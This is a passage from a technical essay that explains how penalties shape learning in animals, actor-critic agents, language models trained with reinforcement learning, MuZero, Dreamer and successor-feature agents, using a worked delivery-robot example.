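The stronger the robot's preference for the long route, the less often it makes the crossings that could weaken that preference. Once it takes the long route 99% of the time, the preference is hard to reverse. If crossing then starts to give a reward of +10, the preference changes by an average of α × 0.99 × 0.01 × (4 − 16), or about −0.12α, per trip. If the robot chose each route half the time, the average change would be −3α, about 25 times as large. The robot still crosses occasionally, so unlike the greedy Q-learner it can discover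 the new reward.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method for training language models and robots, adds a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return. The policy learns from how far each result exceeds or falls short of that estimate. PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. With the limit of 0.2 that Zhu and colleagues used, a penalised action that starts with a probability of 0.5 gets no further downward push from that batch once its probability has fallen to 0.4. The limit affects the size of the changes but not their direction. After training, developers can delete the critic without changing how the policy acts.

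### How the absence of a penalty can reinforce anything

The robot earns 4 for its detour, but in many avoidance experiments the animal earns nothing. A buzzer warns a dog of a shock, the dog jumps over a barrier, and no shock comes. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defence, explains why this was a problem for early learning theorists: aversive events fail to occur nearly all the time, so it is unclear how one more non-occurrence could strengthen a particular response.

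The psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed an answer in 1947, which Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) review along with its rivals in *Avoidance learning*. In Mowrer's two-factor theory, the animal first learns to fear the buzzer because shocks follow it. Jumping then takes the animal away from the buzzer or turns it off, and the drop in fear reinforces the jump. The reinforcer is therefore something that happens at the moment of the response, and the absence of the shock is a by-product. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that the theory's basic ideas still guide work on avoidance.

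Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump at a buzzer and then played the buzzer repeatedly without shocks, a procedure that normally extinguishes fear. The dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped for good, which is hard to explain if fear drives the jump. Krypotos and colleagues also describe rats that learned to avoid shocks delivered at fixed intervals with no warning. Defenders of the fear theory could explain this result more easily, by replying that the passage of time served as the warning.

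An actor-critic learner keeps Mowrer's two factors but stores them separately. The critic learns a value for each state, and the actor learns a preference for each action. The same prediction error trains both. Suppose the buzzer has come to have a value of −10 because a shock of −10 follows it, and the far side of the barrier has a value of 0. With no discounting, the first successful jump gives an error of

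0 + 0 − (−10) = +10

The first 0 is the reward and the second is the value of the safe side. The dog has received nothing, but the result is 10 better than the critic predicted, so the actor's preference for jumping rises. The critic's estimate for the buzzer also rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes to −9, so the next jump produces an error of 9, the one after that 8.1, and so on. If the actor adds a twentieth of each error to a preference that began at 0, then after 20 jumps the critic's estimate has risen to about −1.2 and the preference has reached 4.4. If the only alternative is to stay put, with a preference of 0, the dog now jumps about 99% of the time.

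With further jumps, the error and the critic's version of fear both fall to zero. The preference for jumping remains because no negative error reduces it. Playing the buzzer without shocks likewise returns the buzzer's value to 0 without reducing the preference, which fits what Solomon's dogs did.

*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes experiments that separate this account from the simpler idea that the missing shock is the reward. Rodents first received unavoidable shocks about 10 seconds after a light. The experimenters then opened an escape route and switched the shocks off at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals escaped faster and faster, although there were no shocks left to prevent. Moving from a state with a bad value to one with a good value was apparently enough to reinforce escape.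 The avoidance lasted for many trials but had decayed by about trial 270. The accompanying model allows for this decay by including a small negative reward for crossing the barrier. If that reward is −0.1, the light's value settles at −0.1, so an animal that happens to stay and receives no shock gets an error of +0.1, which slightly reinforces staying.

The actor-critic and the greedy Q-learner thus persist for different reasons. The Q-learner still has a bad estimate for staying put and never tests it, while the actor-critic may have no bad estimate at all.

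Some findings suggest that animals retain more than either machine. According to Krypotos and colleagues, fear can return when experimenters block a well-practised avoidance response, which should not happen if the buzzer's value had simply risen to 0. In Seligman and Johnston's cognitive theory, avoidance persists because the animal expects a shock if it does not respond. Successful avoidance never tests this expectation, but blocking the response while leaving out the shock does, and this treatment reduces later avoidance. In an experiment by De Houwer and colleagues, people who had learned to prevent shocks by pressing particular keys rated a shock as more likely when the key was unavailable, so they had evidently learned what the response prevented. Persistent avoidance is therefore compatible with a bare action tendency, but it doesn't show that the learner retained nothing else.

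### Relief and safety signals

The actor-critic's positive error resembles relief, and it should fade as avoidance becomes reliable. Avoiding something bad could also be a reward in itself, which the learner would get every time. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, looked for such a reward in the brains of 16 people. On some trials, participants chose between two abstract pictures, one with a 60% chance of winning a dollar and the other with a 30% chance. On others, they chose between a 60% and a 30% chance of avoiding the loss of a dollar. Neutral trials served as a baseline.

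Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that responds to rewards, rose both when people won a dollar and when they avoided losing one. It fell when they lost a dollar or missed a win. No region responded more to avoidance than to winning. Kim and colleagues interpret the signal as the value of attaining a goal, which might act as an internal reward. They concluded that it was not a prediction error, because it did not shrink between the first and second halves of the experiment as the outcomes became more predictable.

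The sample was small, and participants learned only a modest preference for the better picture on avoidance trials. Even that picture led to a loss 40% of the time, so nobody reached the stage where the penalty disappears and the avoidance continues. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that habit may contribute at that stage.

A larger study, *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing* (Claes, Laing and colleagues, 2026), found something closer to both patterns. The researchers scanned 82 people who could cancel a burst of loud noise by flicking a switch after one shape but not after another. The substantia nigra, a source of dopamine in the midbrain, was more active in the first four successful avoidance trials than in the last four, as expected if the prediction error fades. Successful avoidance also activated reward regions, including the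 nucleus accumbens, more than a shape combination that had reliably meant no noise. The researchers call their conclusions about mechanism provisional because they did not relate brain activity to individual behaviour or to ratings of relief.

Evidence from rats about dopamine's role in avoidance is mixed. Earlier measurements found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose at the warning signal when rats went on to avoid a shock, but *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement* found that it fell. *Role of the Nucleus Accumbens in Signaled Avoidance Actions* concludes that the region is active during avoidance but not necessary for it. The actor-critic model may describe the learning correctly even if dopamine in this region does not carry the model's error signal.

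A safety signal, such as a tone that follows each successful response, gives the learner something to approach. In a 1975 experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, Morris showed that such a signal could later reinforce behaviour in its own right. Animals also learn to avoid faster if the response takes them to a safe place. They can learn even if the warning stays on after the response, which Mowrer's theory could not easily explain. For an actor-critic, the tone marks a state that is better than those around it, so reaching it produces a positive prediction error. Peter Lovibond's expectancy model instead holds that safety signals inhibit avoidance by changing what the animal expects, without rewarding the response.

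If a green lamp lit up whenever the delivery robot turned away from the flower bed, the lamp could acquire value in the same way. The robot might then do things that switch the lamp on, even where there are no flowers. Without such a lamp or some bonus from the designer, the robot's learning rule gives no internal reward for a penalty that did not happen. The only relief it can produce is a prediction error, which fades.

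### What penalties do to a language model's probabilities

Language models offer a cleaner case of learning from penalties alone, because researchers can remove the rewards. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a model that learned only from its wrong answers went from 63.2% to 75.7% on its first try at a standard set of mathematics problems. Learning only from right answers brought it to 74.1%, and PPO, which used both, to 76.6%.The penalty-trained model improved because the probability taken from wrong tokens went to others. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these into probabilities. In Zhu and colleagues' simplified analysis, a penalty on token y changes the logits as follows, where π is a token's current probability:

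penalised token: −π(y) × [1 − π(y)]

any other token v: +π(v) × π(y)

Suppose the model gives 50% to a wrong token, 40% to the right one and 10% to a third. One penalty on the wrong token, with a step size of 1, changes these to 39.6%, 49.7% and 10.7%. Nearly all the lost probability goes to the right token, but only because the model already gave it a higher probability than the third. If the 40% token had been another mistake, it would have gained just as much, because the penalty contains no information about which token is right.

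The formula also explains why this training can stop by itself. Once the model no longer samples wrong answers, there are no more updates, and the changed probabilities stay as they are. The actor-critic's preference for jumping also stops changing when its error reaches zero. But over hundreds of steps, Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline. Adding the rewards back at a tenth of their normal weight prevented this.

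Penalties on answers that are already unlikely may be one source of trouble. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, describe a "squeezing effect", in which such penalties concentrate probability on the model's favourite answer. Suppose one token has 90% and three others have 6%, 3% and 1%. Under REINFORCE with a step size of 1, penalising the 1% token lifts the favourite to about 96% and cuts the 6% and 3% tokens to less than half of what they had, though neither received a penalty. The favourite's logit rises so much more than theirs that they lose ground. (Zhu and colleagues' simplified formula multiplies every push by the penalised token's own probability, which would make this one a hundred times smaller. REINFORCE and PPO do not.)

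This is compatible with the finding that penalties preserve variety, because the two results concern different starting points. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few options share most of the probability, the probability that a penalty removes from one of them goes mainly to the others in that group. A penalty therefore preserves the alternatives when there are several good candidates, but strengthens the favourite when there is only one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which studies training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, likewise finds that penalties become harmful once the rejected answer is very unlikely, not in general. It reproduces the effect in multiclass logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier, so the cause is not specific to language models.

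The practical importance of squeezing is less certain. Huo and colleagues trained a model with GRPO and found that its ability to solve competition problems within 128 tries did not rise steadily. Interleaving GRPO with a second method that spreads probability out again raised a smaller model's score on one benchmark by 10 percentage points. But these results don't show how much of the narrowing comes from penalties, because GRPO also uses rewards, and training on rewards alone quickly reduced variety in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Rewarding a good answer while penalizing a bad one doesn't necessarily cancel the squeeze either. According to a calculation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the cancellation is complete only at the first token, where both answers share the same context, and weakens as they diverge.

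A penalty for a wrong answer also doesn't identify which step was wrong. GRPO gives the whole answer one score, so every token is pushed in the same direction, including those in correct steps. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines pairs of right and wrong attempts by a model that uses a search engine. In some pairs the attempts were nearly identical, so the penalty on the wrong one pushed down tokens almost indistinguishable from those in the right one. Only comparison across many attempts can separate the error from the correct steps around it. Hamdan and Yuret found that models learn more from near-misses than from random errors, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this finding. Part of the reason may be that a near-miss differs from a correct answer in fewer places, which makes the error easier to isolate.

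None of these updates requires the model to represent a grader, a score or the fact that an answer was wrong. A large model may learn to represent these things anyway, and even to plan, but the learning rule by itself only makes some continuations less likely.

### Whether a critic's negative value represents the penalty

A robot's critic might output −10 at the sight of a flower bed. This number came from the penalty signal, changes with the risk of another penalty and helps shape what the robot does, so one could reasonably call it a prediction of the penalty. A learner with a critic might therefore seem to have more than a mere tendency.

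In the fully trained robot, though, this number may not exist. A critic like PPO's estimates the return under the current policy. Once the robot reliably takes the long route, the depot and the midpoint of that route both have a value of 4, and the far side of the flower bed keeps its value of 6 if the critic still retains that estimate. The robot received the −10 on the step between the depot and the far side, and no state's value now includes it. The robot still avoids the flowers even though every value in the critic is positive.

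The objection is stronger where penalties continue, or where the agent stores a value for each action, as Q-learning does. But a standard critic outputs only how good or bad a state is, as *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* explains in describing its own actor-critic. That output doesn't identify what is bad. A flower bed, a steep kerb and a nearly empty battery could all have a value of −10, and the robot could not tell from that value alone whether to go around the flower bed, slow down for the kerb or recharge the battery. It needs separately learned action tendencies for that.

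An experiment on people shows how a negative value can discourage action without representing what is bad. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, had 47 volunteers learn which pictures called for pressing a button and which for holding still, sometimes to win a pound and sometimes to avoid losing one. The volunteers were much better at learning to press for a win than to avoid a loss, and better at learning to hold still to avoid a loss than for a win. Guitart-Masip and colleagues modelled this with a learned value for each picture that feeds directly into the tendency to press. A negative value discourages pressing even when pressing would prevent the loss, whereas a representation of the loss and its causes would favour pressing in that case.

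The hardest case for this reply is a Q-learner whose trip ends at the flower bed. Because no delivery follows, its estimate for crossing settles at exactly −10, as a reward predictor's would. For that one step, the cached value is effectively a prediction of the penalty signal. But the robot can correct this prediction only by crossing, so its behaviour still fails the revaluation test.

The case is even less clear if the critic is a neural network. A critic that works from camera images has to respond differently to flowers and grass if only the flowers bring a penalty, so its inner layers may well contain something like a flower detector. This could matter on Schroeder's reward theory, because the robot's own recognition of flowers would then contribute to its learning signal. But detecting flowers in view is not the same as predicting that a route leads to them. The robot must choose its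 route at the depot, where the camera shows no flowers for the detector to respond to.

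## What MuZero and Dreamer do with a predicted penalty

MuZero and Dreamer are the best-known programs that learn to predict where an action leads, as the robot would have to do at the depot. After training with the penalty, each program's reward predictor should output about −10 for the step across the flower bed.

MuZero and Dreamer use the predicted penalty at different times. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent uses its model to choose better while it is acting, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself between actions. MuZero plans at decision time, while Dreamer plans in the background by training in imagination.

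### How MuZero chooses an action

DeepMind released MuZero in November 2019 and announced the *Nature* article in December 2020. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that learns to play without knowing the rules. It matched AlphaZero, its predecessor that had the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

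MuZero consists of three functions, all neural networks:

representation: h(observations) = s

dynamics: g(s, a) = r, s′

prediction: f(s) = p, v

The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state s, a list of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and outputs the expected reward r and the next hidden state s′. The prediction function f outputs a policy p and a value v for a hidden state. In the delivery robot, h would encode the view from the depot, g would output a reward of −10 for the short route, and f would give the far side of the bed a value of 6.

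To train these functions, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation, and feeds the recorded actions into g one after another, for five steps. At each step it adds up three errors:

loss = reward error + value error + policy error

The training loss also includes a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing. The reward target is the reward the agent actually received. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next few recorded rewards plus an estimate of the rewards after them. The policy target is the share of the search's visits that went to each action. The penalty from a recorded crossing therefore enters MuZero's training twice, in the reward target for that step and in the value targets for the states before it.

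When MuZero has to act, it runs a tree search, with 50 simulations per decision in Atari and 800 in board games. Each simulation starts from the present hidden state and follows actions already in the tree until it reaches one that the search has not tried. The dynamics function then predicts the reward and the new state, the prediction function supplies a value v for this last state, called the leaf, and the program adds everything up:

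G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv

Here l is the number of steps to the leaf. For each action along the path, MuZero stores the average of the totals found through it. It then picks a real action with probability proportional to how often the simulations chose that action. With γ = 1, a one-step search gives the robot the same totals as before, −4 for the short route and 4 for the long one.

### How Dreamer trains its actor

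Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced Dreamer in *Dream to Control* (December 2019). Its world model compresses camera images into a latent state, predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and predicts the reward from the latent state. The model learns to do this from recorded experience. During training, another network has to reconstruct the images from the latent state, so the state has to keep much of the information in the images.

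The policy, called the actor, learns separately. The program starts from a recorded state, lets the actor choose actions, and has the world model predict the states and rewards that would follow. No real action takes place. A critic estimates the return from each imagined state, and the program combines its estimates with the predicted rewards:

R = r + γ[(1 − λ)v′ + λR′]

In this formula, v′ is the critic's value for the next state, R′ is R computed one step later, and λ sets how much R relies on predicted rewards instead of the critic. The critic learns to predict R, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that only the world model learns directly from real data, while the actor learns from the critic's estimates. A changed penalty therefore has to change the reward predictor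 and then the critic before it can change the actor.

To act, the program encodes the current image, gives the latent state to the actor and carries out the action the actor selects. It does not use the reward predictor.

An agent can also use a world model for decision-time planning, searching through predicted rewards whenever it acts. PlaNet, an earlier agent by some of the Dreamer researchers, does this with the same kind of world model as Dreamer's. Over 20 control tasks with image input, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps, while PlaNet averaged 332. The best model-free agent needed 100 million steps to reach 786. But Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that modern versions of decision-time planning can do as well as background planning or better, including when the task changes.

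The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in a 2023 preprint by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and in *Nature* in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. With one configuration, it outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. It imagines 16 steps ahead and acts, in its designers' words, "without lookahead planning".

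Dreamer 4 moved all learning offline. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, taught it to predict rewards from labelled events, and then trained the policy entirely in imagination. The agent found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games. Every reward was 0 or 1, so these experiments contain no explicit penalties. The learning rule also uses only the sign of the advantage, so a predicted −10 and a predicted −1,000 would have the same effect on the policy if both were worse than the critic expected.

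DreamerV3 remains a common starting point. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes it as representative of its type, and several robotics projects have adapted it.

### Reversing the sign of the prediction

Suppose the operator inserts a line of code between the reward predictor and everything that uses its output. The code replaces each negative number with its absolute value, so −10 becomes +10 and all other predictions stay the same. The sensor still works, and an actual crossing still gives a reward of −10.

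A one-step MuZero search now scores the short route at 10 + 6 = 16 and the long route at 4. If the search considers both, the robot will tend to cross the flower bed on its next trip, although it has had no new experience and none of its weights has changed. The real −10 that follows does not correct it either. It only confirms the predictor's −10, which the inserted code again turns into +10, so the robot would keep driving over the flowers. (Whether an agent of this kind pursues reward as such is a separate matter.)

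Dreamer's robot would keep taking the long route because its actor never receives the predictor's output. The operator could delete the predictor without changing the next trip. In this respect, the actor resembles an avoidance habit.

The resemblance ends once training in imagination resumes, because Dreamer's actor is a habit that the program can retrain from a model. Imagined crossings now return 16, so the actor learns to prefer them. Suppose the actor initially chooses the long route 99% of the time and learns by policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.1, averaging each update over many imagined trips. It would reach even odds after roughly 90 updates, without the robot leaving the depot. The Q-learner in the earlier example needed five real crossings.

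Real rewards may slow this down in DreamerV3. Its critic learns mostly from imagined trips, which have a weight of 1, but also from recorded trips, which have a weight of 0.3. Recorded crossings still contain the original −10, which would keep the critic's values lower for places from which the robot usually went on to cross the bed.

### Penalties beyond the reach of the search

MuZero responded at once in this example because the penalty came on the first step. Suppose instead that the short route begins with a stretch of lane, so that its rewards are 0, −10 and +6. Before the operator's change, the prediction function had learned a value of −4 for the end of the lane from trips that continued across the bed.

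| Where the simulation stops | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of the lane | 0 + (−4) = −4 | 0 + (−4) = −4 |
| Far side of the bed | 0 − 10 + 6 = −4 | 0 + 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Customer | 0 − 10 + 6 + 0 = −4 | 0 + 10 + 6 + 0 = 16 |

A simulation that stops at the end of the lane uses a cached value, and reversing the sign of predicted rewards doesn't change that value. Reversing the cached value as well would give 4 instead of 16, because the −4 already includes the delivery reward. A second simulation down the same route would reach the bed and raise the average to (−4 + 16)/2 = 6, which is enough to beat the long route, but the search has to return to that route after a low first result.

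In board games such as chess, MuZero's only penalty is the −1 for losing, which arrives on the last move. For most of the game, the search doesn't reach that move, so it compares cached values of positions and predicts no penalty. PlaNet has no value function, so a penalty beyond its planning horizon would not influence its choice.

The policy prior can also keep the search away from the route. The prior is the policy that the prediction function outputs, and at each point in the tree the search picks the action with the highest score:

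score(a) = Q̄(a) + P(a) × c × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q̄(a) is the average total found through action a so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and set here to 0 for an untried action. P(a) is the prior, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, n(a) is the number of those that took a, and c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. Because the prior was trained to imitate earlier searches, which avoided the bed, it will be much higher for the long route.

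Suppose the first simulation takes the long route. Its rescaled average soon reaches 1, while the untried short route has only its bonus. The short route then needs a prior of more than about 13% for the search to try it within 50 simulations, or about 3% within 800. At a prior of 1%, the search doesn't try it with either budget, and the robot stays on the long route even though its model would have scored the short one at 16. At a prior of 20%, the search first tries the short route about halfway through its 50 simulations and spends the rest there, so the robot crosses on about half of its trips.

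MuZero's designers can weaken this effect by adding random noise to the prior at the start of the search. If they allow only one simulation, the effect is complete, because MuZero then chooses by the prior alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari well with one simulation, and suggested that the policy network had internalised the benefits of search. In this setting, MuZero would respond to the reversed sign no faster than Dreamer's actor.

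More training would eventually change the prior. In a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, the program repeats its searches on old recordings with the latest network and trains on the results. Some of these searches would find the 16, and training on them would shift the prior towards the short route without any new trips. However, the recorded −10s would still enter the value targets.

### What the model leaves out

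All of this assumes that MuZero's model still outputs −10 for a crossing after the robot has stopped crossing. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well such models evaluate behaviour that the agent does not engage in. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards the real game would have given.

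For the agents' own behaviour, the error was close to zero over the first few steps. It grew with distance up to the limit of what training had covered, which was 10 steps in the first two games and 5 in Breakout. He and colleagues next tried every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and every sequence of four in the other two. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the rewards. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

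These errors limited planning. When He and colleagues gave all actions equal prior probability and estimated leaf values by random play inside the model, search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. With the original prior restored, search beat the policy network alone in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search among actions that the model can evaluate.

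A well-trained robot is in this position with the flower bed. The more reliably it avoids the bed, the fewer crossings remain in its records, and in Atari, MuZero keeps only the most recent 125,000 stretches of play. The robot's prediction for a crossing could then drift. While the sensor is on, upward drift tends to be corrected. If the prediction rises above −2, the short route looks better than the long one, so the robot may cross and add a new −10 to its records. Nothing similar stops the prediction from becoming too low.

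MuZero's model also omits things by design. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require its hidden state to match the real state of the environment or to contain enough information to reconstruct an image. The model follows a principle called value equivalence, which *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines formally. For a given set of policies and value functions, a model is value equivalent if it produces the same updates to those value functions as the real environment would. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that such a model can disregard anything unrelated to the task.

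The robot's hidden state after a crossing therefore need not represent the crushed flowers. If crossing a steep kerb brought the same −10 and the same rewards afterwards, the model could represent both crossings identically. MuZero must still distinguish situations that lead to a penalty from those that don't, and a large network may retain more information than it needs. But training encourages it to represent what happens to the flowers only insofar as that affects reward, value and policy. An aversion to the penalty signal thus fits this model more easily than an aversion to the penalised event. In Dreamer, training the latent state to reconstruct images encourages it to include the flowers, and the reward predictor then estimates the reward from that state.

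Value equivalence would even allow a model to assign the penalty to the wrong step. If only the totals for whole trips had to match, the model could predict −4 for the first step of the original short route and 0 for the second. Reversing the sign would then give 4, the same as the long route. MuZero's separate reward error prevents this where there is enough data, because it trains each predicted reward to match the one received on that step.

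The studies by He and colleagues also show that training for value equivalence does not guarantee it. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason and propose corrections in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. In their usual form, the losses used for this kind of training do not always recover the correct model and value function, even in principle. He and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to agents with additional training objectives, and suggest that learning to reconstruct images might help a model generalise when data are scarce.

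### The reward predictor as a one-step cache

A reward predictor is trained on past rewards. If the operator disconnects the sensor for good and changes nothing else, the predictor continues to output −10 until new experience changes the prediction. Until then, MuZero still uses the −10 in planning, and Dreamer still uses it in its imagined trajectories.

In the simplest kind of model, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each reward received. If that fraction is 0.1, the prediction goes from −10 to −9, then to −8.1, and passes −2 on the sixteenth crossing, when the short route first looks better than the long one. The Q-learner also needed 16 crossings, so prediction alone does not make the planner faster.

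The planner's advantage is that it can use what the robot learns from crossings that don't start at the depot. On the version of the route with the lane, the operator can place the robot at the edge of the bed and have it cross 16 times. A planner that looks far enough ahead will then take the short route on its next trip from the depot, since 0 − 1.85 + 6 is more than 4. The Q-learner will have corrected its estimate for crossing from the edge, but its estimate for leaving the depot by the lane is still −4, so it stays on the long route. A reward predictor thus caches predictions for single steps, and the planner combines them anew for each choice.

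Within that step, the predictor has the same weakness as any cached value. If each crossing also earned the robot 3 points for saving time, the predictor would output −7, with no record of the −10 and the +3. Reversing its sign would give 7 and not 13. (Some designs avoid this by giving penalties a predictor of their own.)

The more time one prediction covers, the more it behaves like a cached return. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a test modelled on neuroscience experiments and similar to the revaluation test. An agent first learns that one destination gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The researchers then cut the first reward to 1 and let the agent learn of the cut only by starting close to that destination, in an area it cannot leave. Finally, they start it midway between the two destinations. An agent that combines its new knowledge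 with its old model should head for the second destination immediately.

The score measures how much further training each method needs, weighted by how often it still fails, so 0 is ideal. In a small grid world, a method that planned thoroughly with a one-step model scored 0. A simpler planner scored 1,680 steps with a one-step model, 24,870 with a two-step model, and 34,770 with a five-step model. A prediction that spans several steps, including the rewards in it, is based on how the agent used to act during those steps.

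van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a task in which a weak cart has to climb a hill. It scored between 2,240 and 6,120 depending on its settings, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method related to Q-learning. MuZero did better than a learner that relies on cached values alone, but even at its best it was some way from ideal.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) gave DreamerV2 and PlaNet a similar test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The agents had to steer a jointed arm towards one of two targets, and neither adapted when the reward for one target fell. When the agents kept their old recordings, the reward predictor went on overestimating that target's reward, because most of its data came from before the change. When the researchers replaced the old recordings with a few random episodes, the predictor learned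 the new reward but no longer predicted rewards accurately elsewhere. PlaNet plans at every step, but this didn't help because the predicted rewards it added up were wrong.

Wan and colleagues also suggest a cause for MuZero's weakness. It updates its value function only for states on paths it has followed, so a change in one part of the environment is slow to affect its value estimates elsewhere. Wan and colleagues did build an agent that adapted well, but its model was much simpler than a neural network. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes to avoid the dilemma by forgetting old recordings only near the change. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that standard PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed again, and proposes using several partial models instead of one. None of these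 tests used negative rewards, but they do involve an outcome that becomes worse than its alternative, as happens when a designer introduces a penalty. The same two problems would arise when a designer removes a penalty.

Engineers sometimes want the reward predictor to stay fixed. A robot on another planet may have no instrument that can measure its reward, so Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, used a frozen reward predictor instead. They trained DreamerV3 agents in simulation for 20 million steps, then damaged the robots by locking a rover's wheel, disabling three of a spacecraft's twelve thrusters, or bending the mount of a robot arm's screwdriver by 15 degrees. For the next 60 minutes of simulated operation, the agents received no rewards. The program updated only the part of the world model that predicts movement,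 and retrained the actor on imagined trips that the frozen predictor scored.

The original policies failed in all three tasks under damage they had not been trained for. The retrained policies quickly recovered part of their performance, but later became erratic and declined, particularly in the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks. Agents that still received real rewards did better throughout. Orsula and colleagues think that updating the movement predictions changed what the latent states represented, so the frozen reward predictor, though unchanged, became inaccurate.

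The early recovery matters more for penalties. A stored prediction of reward was enough to teach the agents new behaviour after the rewards had stopped. A delivery robot built this way could lose a wheel, learn a new way to drive, and in the process relearn to avoid a flower bed whose sensor the operator had removed long before.

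## Agents whose weighting of penalties can be changed without retraining

An operator who has removed a sensor might prefer to tell the robot that flower beds no longer matter. MuZero and Dreamer have no setting for this, because their reward predictors combine everything that happens in a step into one number. Some other agents store what they expect to happen separately from how much each thing counts, or take the desired return as an input. An operator can make these agents seek an outcome that was penalized by changing one or two numbers, in some cases even if the agent cannot plan.

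### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features φ and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

The robot's features could be the number of flower beds it crushes and the payment for the delivery, with weights of −10 and 1. Instead of learning a return for each action, the agent learns how much of each feature to expect from then on, with the usual discounting. These expected totals, written ψ, are the successor features. The value of an action is then

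Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The agent can learn ψ with the same kind of rule as Q-learning, with each feature taking the place of the reward.

| Route | Beds crushed | Delivery payment | Value if a bed counts −10 | Value if a bed counts +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Long | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the operator changes the first weight from −10 to +10, the robot crosses the flower bed on its next trip. It doesn't need to try crossing again first or search through imagined crossings, because, as Murphy notes, a new weight vector is enough to define a new Q function. The change revalues every state at once, so the robot would also favour other flower beds that it had learned to avoid.

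If the feature counts crushed beds, the reversed robot tries to crush beds, the penalised event, even when the sensor is off. If the feature instead counts penalty signals, the robot tries to receive the −10s.

However, ψ assumes that the agent will keep acting as it did when it learned ψ. Suppose the short route begins with a lane, at the end of which the robot can either cross the bed or turn off towards a delivery that pays 3. The trained robot turns off, so its successor features for entering the lane are 0 beds and a payment of 3. After the operator reverses the weight, the robot still values the lane at 3 and the long route at 4, so it takes the long route, although entering the lane and crossing the bed would now return 16. If the operator carried the robot to the end of the lane, it would cross at once. A planner that searched both steps from the depot could find the return of 16.

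Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. If the robot had once learned to deliver without a sensor and had kept those predictions, they would include the crossing, and it would enter the lane. The loss from acting this way, compared with the best policy for the new weights, is at most

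2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

Here d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest ones for which the agent has learned a best policy, φ_max is the largest size of the features in one step, and ε is the error in the estimates. If a robot has learned a best policy only for the old weights, changing the penalty's weight from −10 to +10 gives d = 20. With φ_max = 6, γ = 0.9 and no estimation error, the bound is 2,400, although no trip returns more than 16. The guarantee is informative when a penalty changes slightly, but not when it changes sign.

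In the main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms containing three classes of objects. The reward for each class was a random number between −1 and 1 that changed every 20,000 steps, so an object to avoid in one task could be one to collect in the next. Over 250 tasks, agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an agent that reused its old policies by another method. That agent earned about twice as much as a Q-learning agent.

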